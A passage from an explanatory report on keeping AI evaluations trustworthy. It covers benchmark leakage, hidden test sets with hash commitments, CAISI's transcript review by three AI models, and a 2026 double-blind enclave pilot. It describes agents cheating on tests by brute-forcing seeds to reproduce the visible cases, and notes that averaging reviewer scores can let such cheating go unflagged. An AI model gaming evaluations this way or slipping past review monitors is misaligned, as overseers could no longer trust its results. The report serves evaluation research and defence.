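Evaluators can keep some seeds permanently hidden and use them only for occasional checks. But testing a company's model through its online service sends the questions to the company. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Contracts and promises not to store the questions reduce this risk, but evaluators can't directly verify that companies comply.

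Some organisations therefore control the whole testing environment. NIST's *AITE*, a programme of voluntary tests that began its evaluation period in August 2026, runs models on unseen data in an isolated environment to keep the data out of training. Even with this isolation, repeated scoring gradually makes a hidden set less useful as a test, as Gallego's bound implies.

Permanent secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the cases. An evaluator can instead publish a hash of the hidden set at the start and release the set when retiring it. Until then, the hash shows only that a fixed set exists, and outsiders can't tell whether its questions are fair.

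Transcripts can provide more direct evidence, especially when an agent writes code. A script that tries thousands of seeds until one reproduces the visible test cases would be hard to explain innocently. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI models examine each transcript for known kinds of cheating. The models also receive information about the intended solution, which helps them notice when an agent solved a task another way. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5.

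This approach suits many transcripts, but averaging can hide a minority view. If one reviewer recognises an attack on the generator and gives it a 9 while the other two give it a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case doesn't count. CAISI's instructions include a general category for unexpected kinds of cheating, so a reviewer could report seed recovery even if nobody had listed it.

### The double-blind evaluations of 2026

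*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a way to test a company's model without revealing the questions to the company or the model's weights to the evaluator. Google DeepMind piloted the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with MLCommons, the software non-profit OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing.

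The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory with a key created when the enclave starts. The chip signed a hash of the software in the enclave, and Google and the evaluator each compared it with the hash of the software they expected. Google supplied the model and the evaluator supplied the prompts only after this check. The enclave then ran the test, sent out the agreed results and shut down.

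AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed, and Singapore's institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection, and AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system that the enclave used. The basic guarantee assumes that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider do not collude. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.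 The evaluators therefore had much stronger protection than a contract would have given them, but they still had to trust Google to some extent.

The pilot addresses only one part of the problem of predictable randomness, by making it much harder for prompts to leak to the developer and end up in later training data. Trask and colleagues do not discuss seeds or explain how AVERI selected its prompts from the reserve set. The enclave would protect the prompts just as well if an evaluator chose an unrepresentative set or drew them with a weak generator.

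An enclave could still support a commitment. Outsiders could use its signed hash to check which program drew the test cases, and a signed record of the model's hash to check that the model tested was the frozen one. They would not have to take the evaluator's word for either, but they would have to trust the makers and operators of the hardware.
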